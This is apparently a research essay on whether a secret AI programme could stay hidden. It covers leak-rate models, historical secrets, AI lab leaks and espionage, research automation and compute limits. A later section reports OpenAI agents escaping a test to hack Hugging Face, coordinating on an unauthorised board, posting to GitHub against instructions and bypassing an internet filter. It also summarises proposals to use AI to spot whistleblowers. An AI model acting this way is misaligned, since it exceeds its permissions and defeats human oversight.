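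| Idea | Found in secret | Published | Secret lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption in principle | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| The RSA method | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Digital signatures | Not by the British | 1976 | None |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | At least 16 years |

The NSA stayed ahead for so long partly because it had so little competition. Universities had hardly any cryptographers in the early 1970s, while the agency employed a great many mathematicians. Some of them made codes and others broke them, so a designer could get expert criticism from colleagues inside the agency. The agency also had a constant supply of real foreign codes to practise on. A closed group with these advantages can do without much of what open research provides.

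The NSA's lead was uneven, though. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, of Mitsubishi Electric in Japan, published a different attack on the same cipher. It needed about as many messages as Biham and Shamir's, but the attacker did not have to choose them. A year later Matsui cut the number to about a sixteenth of that. The cipher's tables had no special protection against the new method, so either the NSA did not know of it in the 1970s or did not think it mattered. By the 1990s many more academics were working on codes, and outsiders were finding things that the 1970s designers seem to have missed.

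### What a hidden AI programme gets for free

Unlike the NSA in 1974, a hidden AI programme today would have most of the field's talent outside it, so its staff would depend heavily on what outsiders chose to publish.

Researchers outside a secret programme still publish a lot, and the programme can use their results without contributing any of its own. When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, it published the weights and a long paper explaining how it had built the model. The paper reported that the final training run had used about 2.8 million chip-hours, worth roughly $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier research and experiments. A secret programme could have copied the design, or taken the finished model and trained it further for its own purposes. Even when a model is released without a paper, access to its weights can reveal some of the methods used to make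 it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

The best public measure of this subsidy is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In *How far behind are open models?* (2024), Epoch AI found lags of 5 to 22 months on different tests and summarised the gap as about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months.

A programme that lags in this way needs more computing to match the leaders. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given performance to a third each year, the rate in the RAND report, a programme whose methods are three months behind needs about 1.3 times as much computing as the leaders. A programme a year behind needs three times as much, and one 22 months behind needs 7.5 times as much. A rich government could easily afford 1.3 times as much computing, and perhaps three times as much.

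The lag in open models' performance is only a rough measure of their lag in methods. Some open models trail because their developers have fewer chips rather than worse methods, which would make the lag in methods shorter. In the other direction, companies use new models internally before they release them, so comparing released models understates their lead. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests.

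Methods can spread quickly even when a company tries to hide them. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek showed a similar model ten weeks later, and in January 2025 it released the weights of its R1 model with a paper describing the training. DeepSeek may have had help from o1's answers, as OpenAI has suggested, but it also knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked. That knowledge alone saves a competitor a great deal of time, because it doesn't have to wonder whether an expensive experiment is worth trying. A secret programme would get the same benefit from every product launch.

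A secret programme would learn less from people changing jobs. California law generally prevents companies from barring staff from joining a competitor, so researchers move between the leading laboratories and take what they know with them. A secret programme can hire some of these researchers, but after that it can't learn from them what their former colleagues are doing.

The leading companies are also publishing less. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, its training data and the computing used, citing competition and safety. This could hurt outsiders more than a count of papers would indicate. The study of the First World War found that researchers suffered most from losing access to the top 1% of research, and a company has most reason to withhold its best results. If the leaders published a thousand minor papers a year but kept back their ten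 best ideas, a hidden programme might fall behind even though it had plenty to read.

How far a secret programme fell behind would depend on whether other strong developers kept publishing. A company that is behind its competitors can attract customers and recruits by releasing a good open model, so there may always be somebody with a reason to do it. But the programme can't count on such releases, and it can't ask for more without revealing its interest.

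### Does frontier AI need open collaboration?

The leading AI companies no longer publish much of their best work, and they still make the most capable models. This is good evidence against the stronger claim, made by some people, that nobody can build frontier AI without open collaboration. Whatever the companies lose by not publishing has not been enough to let more open competitors overtake them for long.

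They can manage this partly because they are so large. A company with hundreds or thousands of technical staff can run its own seminars, have one team try to reproduce another's results, and pay people to look for faults. The NSA managed in the same way. The GCHQ mathematicians had far fewer colleagues who could check their work on public-key methods, which may be why Williamson's doubts went unresolved.

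But a company that doesn't publish still learns from outsiders. Its staff read published research, go to conferences, and have friends at rival firms. Above all, it learns from its customers. In October 2025 OpenAI said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. They constantly ask it things its developers never thought of, and complain when it goes wrong.

In April 2025, users found a fault in an OpenAI model that the company's own checks had missed. OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, which hundreds of millions of people used, and within a weekend users noticed that it had become absurdly flattering, praising bad ideas and agreeing with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said that its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, and that it had gone ahead even though some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly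 off.

A hidden programme has no public users. It could employ a few hundred testers with security clearances, but they would not behave like the public. It could also download real conversations, such as those in WildChat, a collection of about a million exchanges with ChatGPT that researchers released in 2024. These show what people asked an older model but not how they would react to a new one.

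How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A model meant to advise ordinary people needs ordinary people to test it, but one meant to write software or prove theorems needs them much less, because a computer can run a program's tests and check a formal proof. The staff of a secret programme could also find many of such a model's faults by using it in their daily work. Like the British code-makers, though, they might find only the faults that mattered to people with jobs like theirs.

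Frontier AI therefore does not need open publication, but no one has yet shown that a group without customers, conferences or movement of staff can keep up with the leaders. A secret team inside a large AI company would keep many of these contacts through its colleagues. A team at an isolated government site would have the published papers, the open-weight models, and whatever its recruits already knew.

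## How long a secret lasts as more people share it

Every colleague who can find a mistake in secret work can also reveal the secret, so organisers need to know roughly how the risk grows as they add people and years. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives a simple formula for this. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that thousands of people could not have faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer, but his formula applies to any secret that a single insider can give away.

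### A formula for the risk of exposure

Grimes defines the leak rate, *p*, as the chance that a person who knows the secret will reveal it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If *N* people know the secret and act independently, all of them stay silent for the year with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so at least one leaks with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Grimes uses this probability as the yearly hazard, the rate at which a secret that has held so far is exposed. If *N* is constant, the chance of exposure within *t* years is 1 − exp(−hazard × *t*).

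The original paper miscalculated the chance of exposure for groups that change in size, because it multiplied the hazard at the end of a period by the length of the whole period. In one example, 5,000 people with an average age of 40 take part in a single event and then gradually die. The calculated chance that somebody had exposed them rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Five weeks after the original paper, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the multiplication with an integral, which adds up the hazard from moment to moment, so the chance of exposure can only rise. The result for a constant group stayed the same. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the corrected version to a growing group, which is the more realistic case for a research programme.

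### Where the leak rate comes from

Nobody can observe *p* directly, so Grimes estimated it from three scandals that insiders exposed. He assumed that by the time each one came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least 50%, and calculated *p* from that.

| Scandal | People | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
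| Tuskegee, where US health officials denied penicillin to black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest figure, about 4 in a million, to give conspiracy theories every benefit of the doubt. That was sensible for his purpose, but someone planning a secret programme would be unwise to rely on such a low estimate.

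The headcounts are very generous. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the entire staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. If 1,000 of them knew, *p* would be 30 times higher. The FBI figure covers all the forensic staff, but only 28 people did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Counting only them gives a *p* of about 4,400 in a million, more than 1,000 times the value Grimes used.

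The Tuskegee study was hardly a secret, because the doctors who ran it published papers about it in medical journals for decades. The public found out in 1972 because someone who objected to the study took the story to a journalist.

All three cases also ended in exposure. The sample can't include secrets that nobody has revealed, and leaving them out makes *p* look too high. Grimes admits this, but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. He may be right, but nobody can check, because secrets that are still being kept can't be counted.

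### A thousand people for three years

Suppose 1,000 people know about a programme that lasts three years. At Grimes's *p*, the yearly hazard is about 0.0041, and the chance of exposure over the three years is about 1%. If *p* is instead 1 in 1,000, an assumed figure, the yearly hazard is 0.63 and the chance of exposure over the three years is 85%.

| People who know | Grimes's *p* (4.1 in a million) | FBI case (245 in a million) | Assumed (1 in 1,000) |
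|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 7% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 48% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 94% | 95% |

The last column rises very little between 1,000 and 10,000 people because Grimes uses a probability, which cannot exceed 1, as a rate. The chance of exposure in one year can therefore never be more than 63%, however many people know. If each person has an independent chance *p* of leaking each year, the chance of exposure by time *t* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺᵗ. This formula gives 95% instead of 85% for 1,000 people, and almost 100% for 10,000. At Grimes's own *p* the two formulas almost agree.

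The model by itself does not rule out a large but short programme. By Grimes's own figures, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with only a 5% risk of exposure, although he writes in his summary that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable. His argument is much stronger against the theory that the moon landings were faked, which would need 411,000 people to keep quiet.

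How many people can share a secret depends heavily on *p*, the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year. Organisers who wanted to keep the risk of exposure below 5% for three years could tell about 4,200 people if Grimes's estimate of *p* were right, but only 17 if *p* were 1 in 1,000.

### Person-years, and when cells pay

When *N* × *p* is small, the hazard is close to *N* × *p*, so the chance of exposure is roughly *p* × *N* × *t*. *N* × *t* is the number of person-years, so 3,000 people for one year are about as risky as 1,000 people for three. If *N* changes, the organisers can add up the person-years from each stage. They can lower the risk by hiring late. A programme with 100 people for two years and 2,000 in the third year uses 2,200 person-years, compared with 3,000 for one with 1,000 people throughout.

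People who leave the programme still count among those who know the secret. At Hanford's turnover of 20% a month, a crew of constant size would have 3.4 times as many current and former members after a year as it had at the start. People who turn down a job also count if they have learned that the programme exists. In the recruitment example, they made up four-fifths of everyone who knew something was going on, and they would have less reason than the staff to protect the secret.

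Grimes doesn't discuss cells, but the approximation shows when they would reduce the risk of a leak. Suppose dividing the staff into cells cuts the leak rate to *k* times its old value but raises the person-years by a fraction *f*, because the work takes longer or needs more people. The risk changes from *p* × *N* × *t* to *kp* × (1 + *f*) × *N* × *t*, so cells reduce it only if *k*(1 + *f*) is below 1.

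Delays between cells stretched the illustrative 60-day project to 80 days, which makes *f* one third. Cells would then have to cut the leak rate by more than a quarter to be worth having. If cells doubled the person-years, they would have to cut the leak rate by more than half.

Whether cells make exposure less likely depends on what the organisers want to hide. In the company with ten cells of 20 people and five leaders, only the leaders could reveal the whole secret by themselves. For the contents of the work, *k* is therefore about 5/205, or 0.024, and cells would make exposure less likely even if the work took 40 times as long. But all 205 people know that the programme exists, and any of them could reveal it. If the organisers want to hide its existence, *k* is close to 1, and the delay could easily make exposure more likely. The exception is a programme like the one at Oak Ridge, where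 most of the workers did not know what they were part of.

### Bletchley Park kept quiet

Bletchley Park, the British centre that broke Germany's Enigma codes in the Second World War, is a good test of how low *p* can be. Its staff, who numbered roughly 9,000 at their peak, had promised to keep the work secret, and many did not tell even their husbands or wives. A few foreign books revealed parts of the story, but the British public learned of it only in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*.

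If 9,000 people knew the secret for the 29 years after the war, they kept it for 261,000 person-years, ignoring deaths. At Grimes's *p*, we would expect about one leak in that time, with about a one in three chance of none. At a *p* of 1 in 1,000, we would expect 261 leaks. If *p* had been higher than about 1 in 90,000, the chance of no leak would have been below 5%.

This doesn't prove that an AI programme could do as well. Many of the staff operated machines or typed, and knew little about what the messages revealed. If only 1,000 people understood the secret, the upper limit on *p* rises to about 1 in 10,000. Almost all the staff also believed in the cause they worked for, and after the war most had little to gain by talking. Bletchley Park is famous partly because its staff kept quiet, so choosing it as an example biases the estimate of *p* downwards, as choosing scandals biases it upwards.

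John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, passed decoded German messages to Soviet intelligence. He didn't tell the public, so the codebreaking stayed secret in Britain for another three decades.

### Los Alamos did not

The Manhattan Project also leaked secrets, on a larger scale. At least four people at Los Alamos gave information to the Soviet Union: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass, and the engineer Oscar Seborer, whose spying became public only in 2019. Other sources supplied plans of the Oak Ridge plant and samples of uranium from the project's laboratory in Canada.

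Los Alamos had about 2,000 staff for a little over two years before Hiroshima, or 4,000 to 5,000 person-years. Four spies worked there in that time, which gives a leak rate of roughly 1 in 1,000 per person per year, about 250 times Grimes's figure. This estimate includes only the spies that historians know about.

The leak rate to the public was evidently much lower, since even the scientists, who knew enough to describe the bomb, didn't tell the newspapers. So *p* depends on who would receive the secret as well as on who knows it. Fuchs and Hall were communists who wanted to help the Soviet Union and had no wish to inform the American public. Hall, who was 19 when he approached the Soviets in 1944, did not want them to face an American monopoly on the bomb.

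Groves's priorities may also have mattered. He worried a great deal about Germany and about Congress, which might have cut off his funding. After the war he told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on preventing indiscretions rather than finding disloyal people. The FBI and Army intelligence divided the job of catching spies between them and did not get on.

Grimes's formula requires people to act independently, and the spies did not. Greenglass spied for a ring run by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, and Fuchs's sister helped him keep in touch with his courier. People in the same laboratory also share a cause, a grievance or a strong habit of silence. These links can make exposure less likely for the same average *p*, because they concentrate the leaks in fewer programmes. If nobody ever leaks in half of all programmes and *p* is 2 in 1,000 in the other half, the average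 is still 1 in 1,000. But over three years the formula gives programmes of 1,000 people a 46% chance of exposure, compared with 85% if every programme had the average *p*.

Grimes also leaves out the risk that outsiders discover a programme without an insider's help, for example through the missing papers Flyorov noticed, a satellite photograph of a data centre or a hacked computer. This risk adds to the hazard from insiders. If the hazard of foreign intelligence services finding a programme this way were 0.2 a year, the chance of exposure over three years would be at least 45%, even if nobody inside talked.

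### Insiders who objected

Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, is a closer match for a secret project at an AI company. The work began in the spring of 2017, and only a few hundred of the company's 88,000 staff knew about it. In August 2018 The Intercept described the project, based on internal documents and a source who objected to the work on moral grounds. About 1,400 employees then signed a letter of protest, and in 2019 Google told the US Senate that it had ended the project.

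If 300 people knew for 16 months, they kept the secret for about 400 person-years before it leaked, which suggests a *p* of about 1 in 400. One leak is weak evidence, and people remember Dragonfly because it leaked. But at that rate, a project with 300 staff would be more likely than not to leak within a year.

Another secret at an AI company lasted better. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI staff discussed their latest work, according to in.gr's *Χάκερ έκλεψε μυστικά της OpenAI* (2024), which cites The New York Times. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the federal authorities, because it saw no sign that a foreign government was involved. The public learned of the theft only in July 2024, when two people told the newspaper. So hundreds of people apparently kept it quiet for about a year, although some were worried about Chinese spying.

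How long a secret lasts may depend on whether insiders think it is wrong. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. At least 90% were insiders, mostly mid-level employees or executives.

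At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but half of those first reports went to someone inside the organisation. By the last report, at least 83% had gone outside. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years, and in a quarter of them it lasted eight years or more. A programme that needed only two or three years might therefore finish while complaints about it were still internal.

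At least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing. Dividing staff into cells may therefore prevent moral objections as well as limit what people can reveal, because someone who sees only a small part of the work may never realise there is anything to object to.

The sample has the same weakness as Grimes's. It contains only famous people whose reports succeeded and doesn't count the colleagues who knew and kept quiet, so nobody can calculate a leak rate from it. It does show why many might keep quiet. Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Whistleblowing laws also vary greatly between countries.

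### A leak that nobody intended

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally revealed its most powerful model, which it was not yet ready to announce. Staff had uploaded drafts and images to the system that ran the company's website, which made every file public unless somebody changed a setting. For some files, nobody had. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them from the system. Anthropic blamed human error.

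One of the files was a draft post announcing Claude Mythos. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training the model and that the model was far ahead of any other at cyberattacks (Nolan, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was testing a new model. It officially announced the model 12 days later, on 7 April (The News International, *Why federal agencies are secretly testing Anthropic’s new ‘Mythos’ model*). Within days of the first leak, Anthropic also accidentally released the source code of its programming tool Claude Code (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, 2026).

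This does not show that Anthropic would have failed to hide a model it was determined to hide. Outside customers were already testing Mythos, and the draft was a launch post that the company had written to publish. A programme trying to hide its existence would not have written one. The files also contained nothing that would help anyone copy the model.

But the mistake didn't require disloyalty or much knowledge of the model. A person who only looks after a website, books travel or pays invoices can expose a programme by accident, so organisers can't lower *p* just by choosing loyal researchers. Accidents may also become easier to find because, as Nolan points out, AI coding tools can now search large collections of public files for anything unusual, which used to take a skilled person a long time.

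### Spies inside AI companies

AI companies can lose secrets to spies as well as through whistleblowers and accidents. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. According to the indictment, he copied them over about a year.

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal agents later arrested an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. According to The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*, they say he planted it about two days before OpenAI found it. Early checks found no evidence that he had taken model weights or source code.

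An unproven accusation suggests how AI tools can help a spy. According to a court filing described in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, an engineer used an internal AI assistant to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers there. He had been in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company.

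OpenAI staff had complained about poor security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, so the "tents" that limited office conversations apparently did much less to limit what people could read. In August 2026, before the device turned up, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, NDTV reports. That is a large share to take off production work while the company is racing against Google and Anthropic.

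Some spies may try to join under a false name. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that Anthropic told investors such applicants had already targeted it and that it expected more. Anthropic has recruited former US intelligence staff to watch for threats from its own employees. A secret programme with security clearances should be better than an ordinary company at spotting a false identity, but background checks didn't stop Fuchs or Hall, who used their real identities.

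People close to insiders are also a risk, though *N* doesn't include them. In November 2026 the head of US intelligence said the government was investigating an alleged Chinese spy who had had an affair with Nvidia's former chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *US probing alleged Chinese spy tied to former Nvidia CEO*. The allegation may be false. Beijing denies it, and The News International's *How one executive's alleged exposure to foreign intelligence* mentions no criminal charges or sign that Nvidia's secrets were compromised. But intelligence services have long used personal relationships, and a programme can't give every friend and partner a security clearance.

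These cases don't give a leak rate for AI companies, because nobody knows how many spies remain undetected. If a foreign state is trying hard to recruit a programme's staff, the Los Alamos rate of 1 in 1,000 is a better guide than Grimes's 4 in a million. Unlike physics in the 1940s, AI companies don't have many people who are ideologically loyal to a rival state, but spies may now expect more money and shorter prison sentences.

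### When people believe a true leak

A leak exposes a secret only if somebody believes it, though Grimes assumes that one leak is enough. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over several years, and they ignored him. Officials also have many other claims to read. Beri and Baker note that the US financial regulator received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. Many of the unrewarded tips may have been true, since rewards go only to people whose information leads to large penalties, often years later.

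The *p* in the formula should therefore be the rate of leaks that people believe. If outsiders believed only one true leak in ten, a *p* of 1 in 1,000 would become 1 in 10,000, and the chance that a secret shared by 1,000 people is exposed within three years would fall from 85% to 25%. But if a second insider later tells the same story without knowing the first, both the ignored leak and the new one become much more believable.

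Soviet leaders worried that the reports from Los Alamos might be an American trick, and their scientists had reason to fear for their lives if the bomb failed. Two spies separately gave them the design of the plutonium bomb, which made a trick less likely, and Soviet scientists checked the information before relying on it.

Documents are usually more convincing than an anonymous source. In the Mythos case, Fortune had the draft, two security researchers had separately found the files, and Anthropic confirmed the story when asked. Google at first refused to discuss Dragonfly, but The Intercept had internal documents, and Google's staff demanded answers. A government could refuse to comment for much longer.

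Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a secret AI programme exists. An anonymous person then claims to work for it. If such a claim would appear in 50% of years with a programme and 30% of years without one, the observer should raise her estimate only to 8%. Leaked documents would be much stronger evidence. If they would appear in 20% of years with a programme, and convincing forgeries would appear in 0.5% of years without one, her estimate should rise from 5% to 68%.

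AI may weaken this kind of evidence by making forgeries easier to make. If convincing fakes appeared in 5% of years instead of 0.5%, the same documents would raise her estimate only to 17%. The organisers of a real programme could exploit this by releasing obvious fakes themselves.

A foreign intelligence service that sees only an 8% chance that a secret programme exists can still check chip purchases or try to recruit someone who might know more. A newspaper normally needs a document or a second source before it publishes, and a government would need stronger evidence still to accuse another of breaking a treaty. A vague leak may therefore help a rival state work out where to look, even if the public learns little from it.

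## Whether AI systems can replace scarce researchers, and the computing this needs

A programme with a smaller staff has fewer people who could leak and needs to recruit fewer scarce researchers. It might cut its staff a great deal through AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do work that human AI researchers and engineers would otherwise do. But AI systems run on chips, and if a programme needs hundreds of thousands of chips, they are harder to hide than people.

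### The case for an AI workforce

The fullest version of the argument is in *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every important field. The post argues that a company could keep an intelligence explosion secret, though its author thinks this is somewhat unlikely.

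Someone working on a secret military project in North Korea might be kept on site for years, take frequent lie-detector tests, and have everything they write read by somebody else. They might also suspect that what they hear about the rest of the project is false. Many autocracies would treat researchers like this if it were cheap and did not ruin their work. Treating AI workers this way might meet both conditions. Their employer can record all their inputs and outputs, question them in ways no person would tolerate, and erase their memories, and no law gives them rights.

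Scher makes similar points about inspection. AI systems are very easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially small models that run on ordinary computers. But there are fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring an AI system than to monitoring a person, so a treaty could let inspectors watch AI workers more closely than human ones.

In the post's version, a company would replace much of its research staff, starting with the junior ones, and move them to other teams so that nobody noticed the departures. A very small group of scientists would then direct thousands of AI workers. Other AI systems would monitor the staff's computers for signs of whistleblowing and identify likely whistleblowers so that managers could keep them off sensitive projects. AI assistants could also give an employee in one cell the single fact she needed from another, without giving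 her wider access. This would reduce much of the delay that cells cause, but anyone who broke into such an assistant could read everything it had access to.

The post lists five objections to its own argument:

- A company might need feedback from millions of customers to train powerful models.
- Foreign spies would probably find out anyway, so a government would gain less from hiding the work.
- More people means more leaks.
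- The chips and their power supply are hard to hide.
- Investors give money more readily to companies that work in public.

If an AI workforce works, it deals with the third objection. On computing, the author replies that a company would build most of its data centres before the explosion started, and that a data centre serving customers looks much like one running AI researchers. Outsiders might notice that the company had far more chips than its customers could be using, but to confirm this they would need to know how many customers it had and how much computing each answer took.

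The author guesses that an intelligence explosion might cost $10–100 billion, but the estimated range, $70 million to $2 trillion, is too wide to be much use. The company could pay for it by selling weaker models to the public, or by giving a few very profitable businesses, such as quantitative trading firms, limited access to better ones.

These replies are much more convincing for a well-known AI company than for a programme that hides its existence. A company with customers, investors and large data centres can hide how far its research has got, but a secret government site has no customers whose demand would explain why it has so many chips. So the post is mainly an argument that a programme can hide its progress, rather than its existence.

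In the comments, one reader expected steady acceleration rather than a sudden jump, and thought that cheap models slightly behind the best would take much of the profit. The author replied that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look sudden from outside if the company released models no more often than before. Another reader thought that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of a model doing research by itself. The author had expected the public to dismiss most such warnings as hype, but became somewhat more optimistic about whistleblowers after the discussion.

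### How much research AI systems do now

Most of the figures on automation come from the companies that sell the AI systems. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", under human supervision. The share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that the index was self-reported and that its own models made the ratings.

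OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, is self-reported too. The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set research priorities. According to Help Net Security, a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

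Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents independently in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the researchers who had worked on them to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

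Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and both companies have released stronger models since. But the result fits the companies' own accounts, in which AI systems do most of the coding and people choose the questions. If those accounts are right, automation is replacing the most plentiful staff first. A secret programme could then manage with fewer engineers, but it would still need some of the few hundred people who can judge which experiments deserve a large budget. Those are also the people whose absence outsiders are most likely to notice.

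Modest automation would not make a secret much safer either. Suppose AI systems did 26% of the work, so that a programme of 1,000 people could manage with 740. If each person independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking each year, the chance of exposure over three years would fall only from 95% to 89%. The programme would have to replace all but 17 people to bring that chance below 5%.

A secret programme also has to obtain AI workers. A frontier company has its own. A separate government site could rent access to a company's model, but the company could then read the questions the site's researchers asked. The site could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own chips, though that model would be a few months behind the best, or by stealing a better one.

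### AI workers that drew attention to themselves

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. Between 11 and 13 July some of them escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably done it on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, according to its technical report on the incident.

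METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored.

OpenAI's agents also posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, in 2026, although their instructions forbade it. In September another OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access during training and asked an outside chatbot a question, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI noticed the September incident itself and stopped the training run.

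*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* relies on AI systems being unable to leave their workplace, but in these cases they could. An employer can record everything its agents do, but it also has to read the records in time to act on them. The messages were recorded, since METR could count them afterwards, but evidently nobody acted on the record before the attack. If the agents had belonged to a secret programme, the victim would have been investigating that programme and would have had no reason to keep quiet.

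Copies of one model also tend to share its faults. More than half of these agents joined in breaking into another company, whereas few engineers in a laboratory of 1,200 would join a colleague who decided to do the same. The leak formula treats each person as an independent risk, an assumption that is even less accurate for copies than it is for people.

A programme could prevent most incidents like this by running its agents on computers with no outside connection. But the site would then lose easy access to new papers, code and models, and staff would have to carry in whatever the agents needed. OpenAI's agents were also practising cyberattacks at the time, which most AI research doesn't require. The Hugging Face attack is therefore strong evidence against using AI workers carelessly in a secret programme, but much weaker evidence against using them at all.

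### What a hidden project could do with fewer chips

Even AI workers that never leaked secrets would need a lot of computing. A programme divides its chips among running the AI workers, doing the experiments they propose, and training the final model. If AI workers are plentiful, they will propose more experiments than the programme has chips to run, so the number of chips will limit its progress more than the number of researchers. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how severe this limit is, and that studies of automated research disagree about it.

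The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to estimate what a hidden project could achieve. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development and check on each other. The deal is safe only if neither side can make much progress by cheating.

According to a passage quoted under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, forecasters estimated how many chips China could hide if it began diverting them a year before the deal and both countries acted competently. Their 80% range was 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing, obtained without giving the United States unambiguous proof. Their median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States finds them later.

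Because of the word "unambiguous", the range includes cases in which American intelligence strongly suspects a hidden project but can't prove it. A government may act on a strong suspicion.

The forecasters also estimated that if a shortage of chips left the project with a tenth of the computing for research, an intelligence explosion would take about six times as long, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

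In their model, a tenfold cut in chips at first slows progress tenfold, because each month of training adds a tenth as much as before. But the project keeps the AI model it has already trained, and its researchers keep finding better methods, so each remaining chip gradually achieves more. The rate of progress partly recovers, until it matches the rate at which methods improve. That rate also falls, because there are fewer chips for experiments, but by less than tenfold.

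If computing falls by a factor of *c*, the slowdown is roughly *c* raised to the power (*ε* + *β*)/(1 + *β*), where *ε* measures how strongly research depends on computing and *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If improvements don't get harder to find, *β* is zero and the slowdown is only *c* to the power *ε*. If they get harder very quickly, better methods can hardly make up for missing chips, and the slowdown is close to *c*. A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut in computing corresponds to a power of about 0.78.

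Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast methods are improving now. The value of *ε* is also uncertain, because the forecasters got it by asking AI researchers for their opinions. The model also assumes that a project never has to start training from scratch. If it did, having few chips would be a greater disadvantage than the estimate implies.

### 500,000 chips against 100 million

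In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The world has about 200 million, and about half of those are used for AI research. The hidden project therefore has about 1/200 as much research computing as everyone else.

The forecasters' sixfold estimate is for a tenfold cut. The lower two rows of this table extrapolate it by assuming that the same power applies to much larger cuts, which nobody has tested:

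| Cut in research computing | Slowdown, low estimate | Slowdown, central | Slowdown, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (the forecasters' estimate) | 3.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 50 times (extrapolated) | 8 | 21 | 34 |
| 200 times (extrapolated) | 18 | 62 | 120 |

On the central figures, the hidden project would need about 62 years to make the progress that 100 million chips would allow in one.

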